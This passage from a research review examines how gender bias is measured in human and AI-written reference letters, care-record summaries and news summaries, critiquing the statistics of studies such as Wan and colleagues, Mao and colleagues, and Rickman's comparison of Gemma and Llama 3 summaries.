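Correll and Benard describe a study by Castilla (2005) of a large firm, where wages grew faster for men and white employees than for women and non-white employees with equally good evaluations. Among the economists, letters that emphasised grindstone qualities were associated with jobs at less prestigious universities, but only for women. Neither result shows that anyone valued the same words differently for different groups, because many other things affect raises and job offers.

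Written praise may also carry an unstated comparison. Correll and Benard discuss the theory that evaluators judge people against expectations for their group, so "very assertive" can mean very assertive for a woman. Identical write-ups of a man and a woman would then express different opinions, and any measure that relies only on the text would miss the difference.

### Different letters may describe different people

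Real letters can describe two groups differently because the candidates' records differ. *Gender Bias in Letters of Recommendation for Cardiothoracic Surgery Applicants* compares 1,277 letters for men with 430 for women, but the men had done better on an exam taken during training, averaging the 61st percentile against the women's 51st. A writer who praised ability more often in the men's letters might have been biased or might have known the exam results.

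Letters for men and women can also differ because of who writes them. In *Gender and culture bias in letters of recommendation*, a study of applicants to master's programmes in computer and data science, female recommenders wrote letters that were about 5% longer and 6% more positive than those by male recommenders. Among the economists, women wrote 19% of the letters for female candidates and 13% of those for male candidates. Women also used more grindstone words than men did when both wrote about the same person, whatever that person's gender. Some of the raw grindstone gap could therefore appear even if every writer treated men and women alike.

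Letters also differ by academic field. Hirtle and Kovner found that letters in macroeconomics and finance were shorter and less positive. If men and women are unevenly distributed across fields, such differences can produce a gender gap in the combined data.

Differences in who applies are harder to deal with, because they can hide bias as well as create the appearance of it. If women with average records are less likely to apply than men with average records, the women who apply will be stronger on average. Equally strong letters for both groups would then understate what the women had done.

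Researchers control for the differences they can observe, so that they compare candidates who are alike on paper. Eberhardt and colleagues controlled for ethnicity, the rank of the candidate's university, years since the doctorate, field, publications, facts about the writer and the length of the letter. The gap in grindstone words fell from 0.064 to 0.051 standard deviations, so these differences explain only about a fifth of it. The gap in teaching words, which was never statistically significant, fell from 0.034 to 0.007.

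They also compared letters by the same writer, which removes any fixed difference in style between writers. Women still got more grindstone language. But this comparison could only use the 18% of writers who had recommended at least one man and one woman. The grindstone and ability gaps were larger among writers who had recommended relatively few women. This might mean experience reduces stereotyping, or that women avoid recommenders who stereotype them.

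Researchers can only control for what they measured. A supervisor knows who rescued a failing experiment and who needed constant help, and neither appears on a CV. Even measured differences can be hard to rule out. Madera and colleagues reported no significant overall difference between men and women on their control variables, but the test's degrees of freedom imply that it used only about 61 of the 174 applicants. Considered separately, time in postdoctoral posts did differ, with men averaging 1.39 years and women 0.72.

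A control can also remove part of the bias a researcher is trying to measure. If prize committees favour men, women have to do more than men to earn the same number of honours. Similar letters for men and women with equal honours would then look fair, although the women deserved better ones.

More powerful text analysis doesn't solve this. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) removed names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender from 8,992 letters to an American anaesthesiology programme. They then trained three older language models (DistilBERT, RoBERTa and Llama 2) to guess the applicant's gender. The best accuracy was 68%, but guessing "man" every time would have achieved 69%, because that was the share of letters written for men. Alexander and colleagues still judge the predictions better than chance,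 partly on a measure that gives both genders equal weight. But "humanitarian", one of the words associated with women, may simply describe applicants who had done humanitarian work.

### Holding the candidate fixed

Experiments can give different evaluators the same record. Correll and Benard describe a 1999 experiment in which Steinpreis, Anders and Ritzke sent academics a real psychologist's CV under a male or a female name. When the CV was from early in her career, about 73% of evaluators thought the man was worth hiring, and about 45% thought the woman was. When it was her much stronger CV from when she came up for tenure, evaluators' ratings did not differ significantly by gender, but they wrote four times as many cautionary comments about the woman. One said they would need evidence that she had won her grants and published her papers on her own.

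This resembles the case of Walsh and Washington. The experiment had 238 participants, according to *Why so Few, Still?*, a review of the obstacles facing women faculty of colour. The fourfold ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how many people wrote comments, because a few sceptics who wrote many comments could account for much of it.

Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *How Tinted Are Your Glasses?*, studied the choice between praising talent and praising effort. They gave 506 academic economists the same details about a job candidate, named either Julia or Thomas, and asked them to pick one of three closing paragraphs for a reference letter. One described the candidate as bright and creative, another as extremely hard-working, and the third emphasised neither quality.

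Overall, the economists made similar choices for Julia and Thomas. But those unfamiliar with the research on gender in academia were 14 percentage points less likely to pick the ability paragraph for Julia than for Thomas, and those familiar with it were 13 points more likely. The second group may have recognised the experiment, because one of the five papers used to measure their knowledge was Eberhardt and colleagues' study of reference letters.

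A parallel experiment with college-educated members of the public replaced the CV with a quiz score. Among participants who associated talent with men or effort with women, the share who chose the ability letter for a man rose from 30% to 69% as his score rose from five to seven correct answers. For a woman with the same increase in score, the share rose only from 28% to 35%. Unobserved differences between the candidates cannot explain this gap, because participants saw only a gender and a score. Only about 28% of participants held these views, so the percentages come from a fairly small group.

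Another 514 economists saw all three versions of the paragraph and chose the one most likely to make them interview the candidate. For Julia, about 61% chose the ability version and 21% chose the hard-working version, compared with 56% and 26% for Thomas. Most of the people who had picked letters chose the one they expected to work best, so some may have weakened Julia's letter while trying to help her.

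### Using these measures on AI write-ups

Auditors can apply the lists of agentic, communal, ability and grindstone words directly to AI text, including AI-written letters. Name-swap pairs make most of the controls unnecessary, because no one chose whether to apply and the auditor knows everything the model was told about the candidate.

Researchers can measure evidence selection much better with an AI evaluator than they could in the letter studies, because they can check whether a fact was in the résumé the evaluator was given. When a letter doesn't mention a prize, a researcher usually doesn't know whether the writer forgot it, left it out or never heard of it. The word lists from the letter studies mainly detect wording bias and are of little use for measuring evidence selection, because a word like "hard-working" expresses an opinion rather than a fact in the record.

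Doubt raisers need to be separated by type. Negativity often involves mentioning an unfavourable fact, such as an employment gap, which an auditor can check against the record and count. Hedges and faint praise are matters of wording, and an auditor should compare them with the noise floor, since a cautious model may hedge about everyone. Standout words such as "exceptional" can't distinguish one group from another if a model applies them to nearly every candidate.

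Some categories fit only the setting they were made for. Eberhardt and colleagues' recruitment list includes phrases such as "tenure track", which would be useless for warehouse jobs or care notes. Their word weights also depend on how common each word is in economists' letters, so an auditor would have to recalculate them for AI text.

Blind coding, in which names and pronouns are removed before anyone judges the tone, is worth keeping. It is also worth accounting for several letters about the same applicant, as Madera and colleagues did. Two hundred write-ups of one résumé can show precisely how a model treats that résumé, but they are evidence about only one applicant.

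The reader experiment would need almost no changes to test an AI evaluator. If a model mentioned an employment gap more often for Washington than for Walsh, an auditor could give managers write-ups differing only in whether they mentioned the gap, and see whether this affected whom they chose to interview.

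## Reference letters written by language models

In 2023, researchers began applying the word categories from the letter studies to AI-written reference letters. Comparing letters for men and women measures different things depending on how much information about the candidate the model receives.

### Letters from a name and letters from a biography

In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo, to write reference letters. For 120 of the letters, the prompt gave only a name (always Kelly or Joseph), a gender, an age and an occupation. For the rest, it gave two paragraphs about a real person's life and career, adapted from Wikipedia. Wan and colleagues changed the names and pronouns in each biography to make a male and a female version, which gave them 6,028 ChatGPT letters in 3,014 name-swap pairs. Alpaca,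 a small open model, also wrote letters from the biographies, and 4,228 of them were usable.

When the model has only a name and a short description, it has to invent nearly everything else. In one letter for Joseph, a 60-year-old writer, the supposed referee claims to have known him for over 15 years and praises his editorial, report and academic writing. The prompt mentioned neither the acquaintance nor these kinds of writing. Such letters show what a model assumes about men and women when it knows almost nothing about them, but not how it selects evidence, because it can't leave out Kelly's prize if the prompt doesn't mention one.

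A biography gives the model facts to choose from. In one letter, ChatGPT lists an actress's films and awards, then calls her "a devoted mother to her two sons". If the biography includes the sons, an auditor can compare how often ChatGPT mentions them for a mother and for a father. The difference is the mention-rate gap. Wan and colleagues measured vocabulary and style instead, so even their biography letters provide little direct evidence of which facts the models selected.

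### What the 2023 letters contained

For the name-only letters, Wan and colleagues calculated an odds ratio for each word category:

odds ratio = (category words ÷ other words, in men's letters) ÷ (category words ÷ other words, in women's letters)

A ratio above 1 means the category was more common in Joseph's letters. The ratio was 1.18 for agentic words, 1.08 for ability, 1.07 for leadership and 1.06 for standout words, but 0.91 for communal words and 0.84 for words about home and family. A ratio of 1.18 means that if 100 of every 10,000 words in Kelly's letters were agentic, about 118 of every 10,000 would be in Joseph's.

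These ratios came without margins of error. The highest, 1.25 for "masculine" words, largely repeats the agentic result, because nine of the ten entries on the agentic list are also on the masculine list.

Wan and colleagues used classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to label each sentence in the biography letters as formal or informal, positive or negative, and agentic or communal. ChatGPT's letters for men were more agentic (t = 10.47) and more positive (t = 5.93) than its letters for women, but there was no clear difference in formality (t = 1.48). Alpaca's letters for men were more agentic (t = 8.42) and more formal (t = 3.04), but there was no clear difference in positivity (t = 1.47).

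Chance can't explain a t-value of 10.47, but with 6,000 letters even a modest difference produces one that large. Multiplying it by √(2 ÷ 3,014) gives a gap of about 0.27 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen letter for a man would be more agentic than one for a woman about 58% of the time.

Wan and colleagues also examined whether the bias was worse in the parts the models made up. They used a program that checks whether one text follows from another, and counted a sentence as invented if it did not follow from the biography. Compared with the whole letters, the invented sentences in ChatGPT's letters were more formal and more positive for men, and less agentic for women. They concluded that invention amplifies the bias.

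Their own p-values suggest otherwise. They tested only whether invented sentences were more agentic in men's letters and less agentic in women's. For ChatGPT, the men's one-sided p-value was 1.00, which means the difference ran strongly in the other direction, so the invented sentences were less agentic for men too. For every style measure in both models, whenever the result was significant for one gender, the p-value for the other was 0.99 or 1.00. The models probably filled space with similar kinds of sentences for everyone. To show amplification, Wan and colleagues needed to compare the gender gap in the invented sentences with the gap in the rest of the letter.

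An auditor could measure evidence selection by reversing the program, so that it checks whether each fact in the biography follows from the letter.

### The Language Agency Classifier

The agency results depend on a fairly poor classifier. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (Wan and Chang, 2024) tested it on 373 new sentences, and it labelled only 66% correctly. The paper's replacement, the Language Agency Classifier, labelled 92% correctly.

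To build the classifier, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite sentences from Wikipedia biographies twice, once to stress achievement (agentic) and once to stress service or relationships (communal). Human annotators checked the labels, which left 3,724 sentences for training and testing a small language model called BERT. Because each original sentence had both an agentic and a communal version, the classifier couldn't just learn to label sentences about women as communal.

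The new classifier may not score 92% on real letters, because its test sentences came from the same process as its training sentences. The older classifier had also scored about 90% on its own test data. The new one also has to label every sentence agentic or communal, even one that only gives the referee's contact details.

Wan and Chang report that matching words against agentic and communal lists was only 47% accurate. Calling every test sentence communal would also score 47%, so the lists probably matched nothing in most of these short sentences. The lists may work better on whole letters.

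The new classifier did confirm the gap in the 2023 biography letters, where it labelled 57.5% of sentences about men and 55.2% of sentences about women as agentic. Wan and Chang report a gap of 4.6 points because they subtract the communal share from the agentic share before comparing men with women. The two shares always add up to 100%, so this doubles the difference. The 2.3-point difference in the agentic share amounts to less than half a sentence in a 20-sentence letter.

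They then generated new texts with GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The prompts gave a name, race and gender, plus an occupation and age or an academic department, but no record. These are the gender gaps on their doubled scale, where a positive number means more agentic language about men:

| Type of text | Comparison texts | GPT-3.5 | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 10.1 | 8.5 | 10.9 | 8.5 |
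| Professor reviews | 1.9 | 6.6 | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| Reference letters | 4.6 | 9.3 | 10.8 | 9.4 |

Wan and Chang conclude that language models show more gender bias than human writers, but only the professor reviews support this well. For biographies, two of the three models had a smaller gap than the human texts. For reference letters, Wan and Chang couldn't find a large public collection written by humans, so they used the model-written letters from 2023 instead. The human biographies and reviews also describe real people, whose careers differ.

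The reference-letter row is more useful for comparing models that were given a record with models that were not. The gap was about half as large when models wrote the letters from biographies. Models may rely less on stereotypes when they have facts to use, but the prompts and some of the models also differed.

All three models used the least agentic language in letters for Black candidates. In Llama 3's letters, the agentic share exceeded the communal share by 21 points for White candidates and 9 points for Black candidates.

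Telling the models to show no bias in agency by gender or race had mixed results. GPT-3.5's gender gap in letters fell from 9.3 to 2.3, but Mistral's rose slightly. The instruction also created a new racial gap for GPT-3.5. The balance of agentic over communal language fell from 10 points to −5 for Asian candidates, while the other groups ended up between 8 and 9.

### Two hundred names and six prompts

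Two names are a weak basis for conclusions about gender. *What's in a Name?* (Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues, 2024) used 100 historically male and 100 historically female names. In May and June 2023, research assistants entered six prompts for each name into ChatGPT-3.5 by hand, opening a new session each time. The prompts gave only a name and the purpose of the letter, so ChatGPT also made up most of the content of these letters.

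Letters for women contained more social words, such as "family" and "friend", on five of the six prompts. The results for agentic and communal words were less consistent:

| Purpose of the letter | More agentic words for | More communal words for |
|---|---|---|
| Research position | Neither | Neither |
| Early career award | Men | Neither |
| Kind colleague award | Men | Women |
| Research position in Colorado | Neither | Neither |
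| Outstanding biological scientist award | Women | Women |
| Hardworking and compassionate colleague award | Women | Women |

Depending on the prompt, a researcher who tried only one of these could have reported a bias towards men, a bias towards women or no difference in agentic language. Later summaries omit this variation. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) cites the study as finding more agentic terms in letters for men, which is true of two of the six prompts.

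Kaplan and colleagues also generated 100 letters each for Mary and James, using the early career award prompt. Across the 200 names, this prompt had produced more agentic words for men, but Mary's letters contained more of them than James's. Repeating a prompt helps measure the noise floor, but it can't show whether a name is typical of its gender. Kelly and Joseph may be no more representative than Mary and James.

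### A test on a 2025 model

Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, tested ChatGPT-5.0 in October 2025. They wrote 30 prompts describing an applicant to an orthopaedic surgery residency and the applicant's relationship with the referee, and ran each prompt with the applicant named Hannah and with the applicant named Eric. Agentic words made up 2.11% of Hannah's letters and 2.15% of Eric's. Communal words made up 0.86% of Hannah's and 0.88% of Eric's. Neither difference was significant.

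Hannah's letters did contain more auxiliary verbs, personal pronouns and words about communication. Mao and colleagues then repeated the test with the name Alex and changed only the pronouns. All three differences disappeared, but the letters for women now contained more "prosocial" words.

The differences that Mao and colleagues call "nuanced and systematic" look more like chance. Excluding words that directly state gender, there were 60 comparisons across the two runs, each tested at the 5% level. About three should have shown a difference by chance, and four did. None of the four would remain significant after a standard correction for the number of tests.

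This is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT's letters had become unbiased. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.53 standard deviations or more, roughly twice the agency gap in the 2023 biography letters. It also used different prompts and names from the earlier studies, and it didn't test models released since.

### Finding gendered words without a list

A preset list can miss gendered language that nobody thought to include. Alexander and colleagues instead identified the words in human-written residency letters that led their models to guess that an applicant was a man or a woman. "Delightful" and "wonderful" pointed towards women, and "military" and "combat" towards men. Hiding the word "leadership" changed one model's guess from man to woman nine times and from woman to man three times.

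They then hid the most predictive words and retrained the models. DistilBERT's accuracy fell from 63% to 60%, which means much of the remaining signal was not in those words. Llama 2's accuracy rose from 61% to 69%, but apparently only because it now predicted "man" every time, which is correct for 69% of the letters.

This method would give clearer results on AI-written name-swap pairs, where half the letters are for women. If a program reliably guesses gender correctly more than 50% of the time with names and pronouns removed, it must be picking up differences that the name swap caused.

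### Do communal words hurt the candidate?

Wan and colleagues, Wan and Chang, Kaplan and colleagues, and Mao and colleagues all measured text, and none tested whether readers treated the candidates differently.

More communal words would mean worse treatment only if readers responded to differences as small as half a sentence per letter and valued the communal language less than whatever it replaced. Sometimes it replaces nothing. For the compassionate colleague award, women's letters contained more of both communal and agentic words, and it is hard to say which gender that favours, particularly when the award is for compassion.

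Madera, Hebl and Martin found that communal descriptions in human letters were linked to worse hiring judgments. This is the best evidence that communal wording hurts applicants, but weaker research by some applicants may explain both the wording and the judgments. In the later experiment on doubt raisers, even faint praise did not significantly lower ratings, and a few extra communal words would probably have less effect.

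AAMC's *AI will now draft your residency recommendation letter* describes a small blind test in which ten faculty members rated AI-rewritten letters for seven applicants as better overall than the originals. The test was about the quality of the letters, not gender.

The reader may also be an AI system. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models scored candidates against job adverts written in agentic or communal language. Women averaged 6.72 with the agentic adverts and 7.53 with the communal ones, while men averaged 6.85 and 7.11, a difference that was not significant. Such wording can therefore affect an AI reader's scores when it describes the job, but these results don't show whether it has a similar effect when it describes the candidate.

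## Care-record summaries with the gender swapped

Summaries test evidence selection more directly than reference letters do, because summarising is mostly deciding what to leave out. In social care, these omissions can affect how much help someone gets, since councils award care based on need and a busy care manager may read a summary instead of a file that covers decades. Leaving out a problem such as an employment gap helps a job applicant, but an older person may miss out on help at home if the summary omits a fall or a dementia diagnosis.

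Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, compared summaries of male and female versions of 617 real care records from a London local authority. Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, both open models from 2024, wrote summaries, as did BART and T5, two 2019 models used as benchmarks. All four models are old by late 2026, so the results may not apply to newer ones.

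### Making the pairs

The records date from 2010 to 2020 and contain social workers' "pen portraits" of older people's needs. Rickman kept portraits of 200 to 500 words, because longer ones overloaded the computer's graphics card. He also left out portraits that would describe a different situation if the gender changed, such as those mentioning domestic violence or a mastectomy.

Llama 3 first copied each portrait, correcting the spelling and punctuation, and then rewrote the clean copy for the other gender. Without the first step, the original would have contained typing errors that the swapped version lacked, and those errors could have affected the summaries. A program then compared the two versions, and Rickman discarded any pair whose versions differed in the number of sentences or words per sentence, not counting words such as "man" and "woman". Of the 617 remaining pairs, 361 were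 originally about women and 256 about men, with an average age of 82.5.

Llama 3 prepared the records and was also one of the four models tested, which is a little awkward. A word count wouldn't reveal whether it had replaced one word with another. But a biased rewrite would have affected every model's summaries, and Llama 3's own showed no gender difference, so the rewriting is unlikely to explain the differences in Gemma's.

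Each model summarised each version six times, once with no length limit and once each with limits of 50, 75, 100, 150 and 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), for a total of 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), the university's announcement of the study, gives this as the number of pairs, but there were 14,808 pairs.

The standard that Rickman applied is *counterfactual fairness*, which requires a model to treat a person as it would if only their gender were different. For a record *x* and any possible output *y*:

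P(*y* | record *x*, woman) = P(*y* | record *x*, man)

Under this definition, a model is fair if it is equally likely to write any given summary for Mr Smith as for Mrs Smith, so the summaries it writes for them on a single run can still differ.

### A sentiment tool with its own gender bias

The first comparison used sentiment analysis, in which a program scores how positive or negative a text is. Rickman tested three such programs on the original records before using any on the summaries. The two versions of each record described the same needs, so an unbiased program should have given them about the same score. Regard and SiEBERT did. The third program, based on a small language model called DistilBERT, scored the male versions as more negative, so Rickman dropped it.

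The difference was small, about 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1 according to the appendices to the working paper, Rickman (2025), but it was consistent enough to rule out chance (t = −29.5). Gemma's summaries later showed a gap of almost the same size, 0.0069, when measured with Regard. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but the DistilBERT tool could have made an unbiased summariser look about as biased as Gemma. An auditor who uses an AI system to judge write-ups should first run the same check on that system.

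Both remaining programs rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive than its summaries of men. But the correlation between their scores was only 0.09, and they found gender gaps in opposite directions for BART. Even a reliable sentiment score would be hard to interpret here, because a summary that leaves out someone's illnesses will probably sound more positive.

### Topics and words

Rickman then separated *inclusion bias*, where summaries for men and women cover different topics, from *linguistic bias*, where they cover the same topics in different words. Inclusion bias is a form of evidence selection.

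To measure inclusion bias, Rickman made lists of terms for four themes and counted how often each model used them. Gemma and Llama 3 searched the records for candidate terms, and Rickman removed the irrelevant ones by hand. These are the totals for the two newer models:

| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
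| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used about 5% more physical-health terms, 8% more mental-health terms and 10% more appearance terms for men than for women. All three differences were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, but they were modest in any single summary. Across 3,702 summaries for each gender, men got an average of one extra physical-health term in every five or six summaries and one extra mental-health term in every fourteen.

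The differences in individual words were larger. Gemma used "complex" 105 times for women and 167 times for men, "unable" 276 and 373 times respectively, and "disabled" once and 18 times. "Despite" was more common for women (753 to 478), often in sentences about how well a woman was managing despite her impairments. In one pair, the summaries listed the same conditions, including diabetes and dementia, but described only the man's medical history as "complex".

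Rickman concludes that Gemma described men's disabilities more directly. The examples support this more clearly than the word counts do. "Able" was also more common for men (848 to 689), so men's summaries may just have contained more statements about what the person could and couldn't do.

Some examples could count as bias in either inclusion or wording. Gemma wrote that one man had been treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, but described the same illnesses in the woman's version as "health complications". Rickman treats this as inclusion bias, although it could equally be vague wording for facts that Gemma included. An auditor who wants to count mentions needs a rule for such cases in advance, such as counting a diagnosis only if a reader could name it from the summary.

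Llama 3 showed no significant differences in sentiment, themes or individual words. Its physical-health total was 0.6% lower for men, with a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points if every word were an independent observation. Even if the true margin were 50% larger, the result would rule out a gap as big as Gemma's. A model of about Gemma's size and age can therefore summarise the same records without this bias.

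### Openings that use up the summary

Gemma's vocabulary differed most in its use of "text", a word unrelated to care, which appeared 5,042 times in the women's summaries and 2,726 times in the men's. "Describe" appeared 3,295 times in the women's and 1,764 times in the men's. Gemma more often began a woman's summary with a phrase such as "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", and a man's with a statement about Mr Smith himself.

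This habit could cause a summary to omit facts without any judgment about which facts matter. If the limit is 50 tokens, or roughly 40 words, an opening such as "The text describes Mrs. Smith's current situation and her healthcare needs" takes up perhaps 15 tokens and contains no information about her health. Gemma's matching summary used that space for Mr Smith's referral for reassessment after a serious fall and a broken bone in his neck.

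If this explains the missing facts, the gender gap should be widest in the shortest summaries and shrink when there is no length limit. Rickman tested whether the sentiment gap depended on the length limit and found no significant effect. But that test combined all four models, which could have hidden an effect in Gemma, and the study doesn't report theme counts for each limit, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

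It would still be gender bias, because changing the gender changed the opening. But it would be easier to fix than a tendency to treat women's illnesses as unimportant. A council could tell the model to start with the person's main needs and then repeat the test.

### Omission or invention

When a diagnosis appears only in the man's summary, Gemma may have left it out of the woman's or made it up for the man. To find out which, Rickman searched the records and summaries for 54 medical terms. If a summary contained a term that was missing from its source record, Gemma had made the term up.

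A search of 29,616 summaries for 54 terms, or 1,599,264 term-summary pairs, found 18 invented terms across all four models, 11 for women and 7 for men. Gemma used 674 more physical-health terms for men than for women, so invented diagnoses can explain very little of the gap, and most of it must come from omission.

The figure of 1.6 million makes the models look more accurate than they were, because most of those opportunities were for diagnoses that no sensible summary would have mentioned. A more useful figure is one invented term per about 1,600 summaries, which is still very low.

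However, the check covers only diagnoses. One pair of summaries describes an 84-year-old who lives alone. Gemma wrote that the man had "no care package and poor mobility", but called the woman "independent and able to maintain her personal care". The claim that she is independent may come from the record or be invented, and a search for medical terms can't show which. A false statement that someone can wash and dress without help could do more harm than an invented diagnosis.

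The same search could have measured evidence selection directly by taking the records that contain each diagnosis and comparing how often their male and female summaries mention it. Rickman's theme totals are less precise because they count words, so a summary that repeats "dementia" three times contributes as much as three summaries that mention it once each.

### How far to trust the counts

The theme tests treat every word as a separate piece of evidence. But the six summaries of a record at different lengths tend to repeat each other. If Gemma writes "complex" in all six summaries of one man's record, that is closer to one observation than six. The problem is probably worse for BART, because the working paper's sentiment estimates for it are identical at the 300-token limit and with no limit, which suggests that the same summaries went into the data twice.

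Rickman ran checks that allow for repeated summaries of the same record, but only on sentiment. In one, Rickman resampled whole records 1,000 times. Gemma's sentiment gap was significant in all 1,000 samples when measured with SiEBERT and in 962 when measured with Regard. The gaps for BART and T5 were significant in only about a third to two thirds of the samples, and neither was significant in another check. The theme and word counts need similar corrections because summaries of the same record are not independent. Gemma's physical-health gap would probably remain significant after a moderate correction, since its standard error would have to double before the result became borderline.

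The word-level results are somewhat more reliable. Rickman reported a word only if it passed both a test on the pooled counts and a regression that compared summaries of the same record. This standard can exclude rare words that matter to the person they describe. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, not a significant difference. But in one pair, it added a sentence about "unwise decisions" regarding care to the woman's summary and not to the man's, and a social worker might well act on that sentence.

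The theme lists are crude. The program matched the beginnings of words, so "uti", for urinary tract infection, would also match "utilise", and "pain" would match "painting". Such mistakes affect both genders and mostly add noise. The physical-health list also includes "care needs", which is a more serious problem, because "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs" counts as a mention of physical health even though it names no condition. Gemma used such openings more often for women, so the real gap in named health problems may be larger than 5%.

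Opposite differences can also cancel out within a theme. Gemma used about as many subjective terms for men as for women, but only because it used "needs" 447 more times for women. Without that word, it would have used about 460 more subjective terms for men. Adding or removing one word on a hand-built list can therefore change the result for a theme.

Rickman also did not measure a noise floor. The Llama 3 result partly makes up for this, because that model went through the same process and showed no gender difference. The main findings for both newer models also held in about 400 artificial case notes. A stronger design would include a harmless change as a control, such as replacing "Mrs Smith" with "Mrs Jones". If that changed a care summary as much as replacing "Mrs Smith" with "Mr Smith", gender would not be the explanation. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of AI triage in emergency departments,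 includes swaps that change a patient's name but not their gender or race, such as Keisha to Aaliyah, and also measures the noise floor.

Nobody in the study made a care decision. Rickman argues that a manager who reads that a man is "unable" to do something may see his case as more urgent than that of a woman who "requires assistance". This is reasonable, but a social worker would normally also assess the person face to face, which might correct the impression. LSE reports that more than half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, but it is unclear which models they use. So there is no direct evidence that Gemma's summaries have deprived any woman of care.

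### News summaries and who gets mentioned

Steen and Markert (2023) introduced the term "inclusion bias" in *Bias in News Summarization* and found almost none. They made 20 versions of each of 683 newswire articles, changing first names, pronouns and titles so that half the people in an article were men and half were women. They then ran these versions through seven summarisers: two versions each of BART and Pegasus, which were built for summarising, and three sizes of Llama 2.

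Their definition of inclusion bias concerns people rather than topics. If an article mentions a man and a woman, gender should not affect which of them appears in the summary. To score it, they divided the odds of inclusion for the favoured gender by the odds for the other, then subtracted 1, so that a fair summariser scores 0:

inclusion bias = [*p*₁ ÷ (1 − *p*₁)] ÷ [*p*₂ ÷ (1 − *p*₂)] − 1

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are, for each gender, the share of people in the articles who also appear in the summaries. The seven summarisers scored between 0.00 and 0.04. A summariser that mentioned 50% of the people of one gender and about 51% of the other would score 0.04.

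A score near zero is convincing only if the method can detect bias when it exists. Steen and Markert tested this by telling one of the Llama 2 models to focus on the women in each article, and its score rose to 0.71. Few studies of AI write-ups include such a check, although it takes little effort. A researcher could do the same with care records by telling a model to play down women's health problems and checking whether the bias shows up in the theme counts.

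The news summaries did show bias in other ways. The models added people without support from the article, and 81% to 94% of those whose gender the researchers could classify were men. Many were political figures from the period of the articles, such as Mikhail Gorbachev. One version of BART wrote "first woman" or "first female" 23 times, typically about appointments to powerful positions, but wrote "first man" once and never wrote "first male".

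*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) repeated the measurements on eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Inclusion scores were still low, from 0.007 to 0.088, and invented people still skewed heavily towards one gender. These figures have no margins of error, so the small differences between models may not mean much.

The news results are compatible with Rickman's findings because the two studies measured different things. A care record has one main subject, whom any summary has to mention. The news study measured only whether a person appeared, so it would have missed a summariser that mentioned men and women equally often but left out the women's achievements. News articles also give a summariser fewer opportunities to show bias, since they usually put the most important facts first and a summariser can do well by following that order. Steen and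 Markert warn that bias might appear where choosing what to include is harder.

### Deciding again from a masked summary

Counting words can show that two summaries differ, but not whether the difference matters. Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, tested whether it matters by having a model make a decision based on the summary. They worked with the Dutch government's employment and social security agency and tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in English and Dutch.

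They used 70 short texts, each about a person's request for something such as a loan, visa or job offer, with arguments for and against. They varied the person's age, gender and background, either by stating the gender and background or by using a name that suggested them. In the first experiment, the model read the text and answered yes or no. In the second, it summarised the text, a program masked the words that revealed the person's group, and the model decided from the masked summary.

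If the program in the second experiment masked the original texts, all versions of a request would become identical and any gap between groups would disappear. A consistent gap after masking the summaries must therefore come from what the model included or how it worded the summaries, provided that the program removed every clue.

This table shows how stating each characteristic in English changed the odds of a yes. A value of 1.00 means no change, and 1.39 would raise a 50% chance to about 58%.

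| Comparison | GPT-3.5, full text | GPT-3.5, masked summary | GPT-4o, full text | GPT-4o, masked summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman rather than man | 1.21 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| African-American rather than European-American | 1.17 | 1.06 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| Aged 25 rather than 65 | 1.20 | 1.08 | 1.26 | 1.01 |

Both models favoured women, younger people and African-Americans when they decided from the full text, but these preferences almost disappeared with masked summaries. Huijzer and Chen made 64 comparisons using the summaries, across both models, both languages and both ways of indicating the group. Only one was significant, an age effect for GPT-3.5 in English, whereas about three would be expected by chance. The length and sentiment of the summaries also hardly differed between groups.

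This is good evidence that the two models did not consistently slant these summaries enough to change their own decisions. The test needs no list of suspicious words, so it can detect an omitted argument, a colder tone or several small changes that add up, as long as they push the decision in the same direction.

An average across cases will miss a slant that changes direction from case to case. If a model left out women's strongest points in loan applications and men's in visa applications, the average slant could be zero. Examining each type of case separately solves this, as in the police-chief experiment.

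The test is also weak when the answer is obvious. Huijzer and Chen meant the texts to be balanced, but many produced an almost certain yes or no. When the requests were in English and stated the characteristics, GPT-4o's average probability of a yes was between 5% and 95% for only 18 of the 70. A summary could omit an important argument about one of the other 52 without changing the answer. The texts also averaged only 120 words, so there was less to leave out than in a care record.

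A real care manager knows whether the summary is about Mr or Mrs Smith and may interpret "managing well" differently for each. The masked test excludes this weighting bias by design. It also can't show how a person would react, because the reader is the same model that wrote the summary. A person might notice a change in tone that has no effect on GPT-4o, or ignore one that does.

The masking test would suit Gemma's care summaries, because words such as "unable" and "complex" would remain after masking removed the names and pronouns. Most people in the records clearly need some help, so a yes-or-no question would not distinguish well between them. An auditor could instead ask how many hours of care each person should get per week, and ask experienced care managers the same question.

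## Résumé summaries with only the name changed

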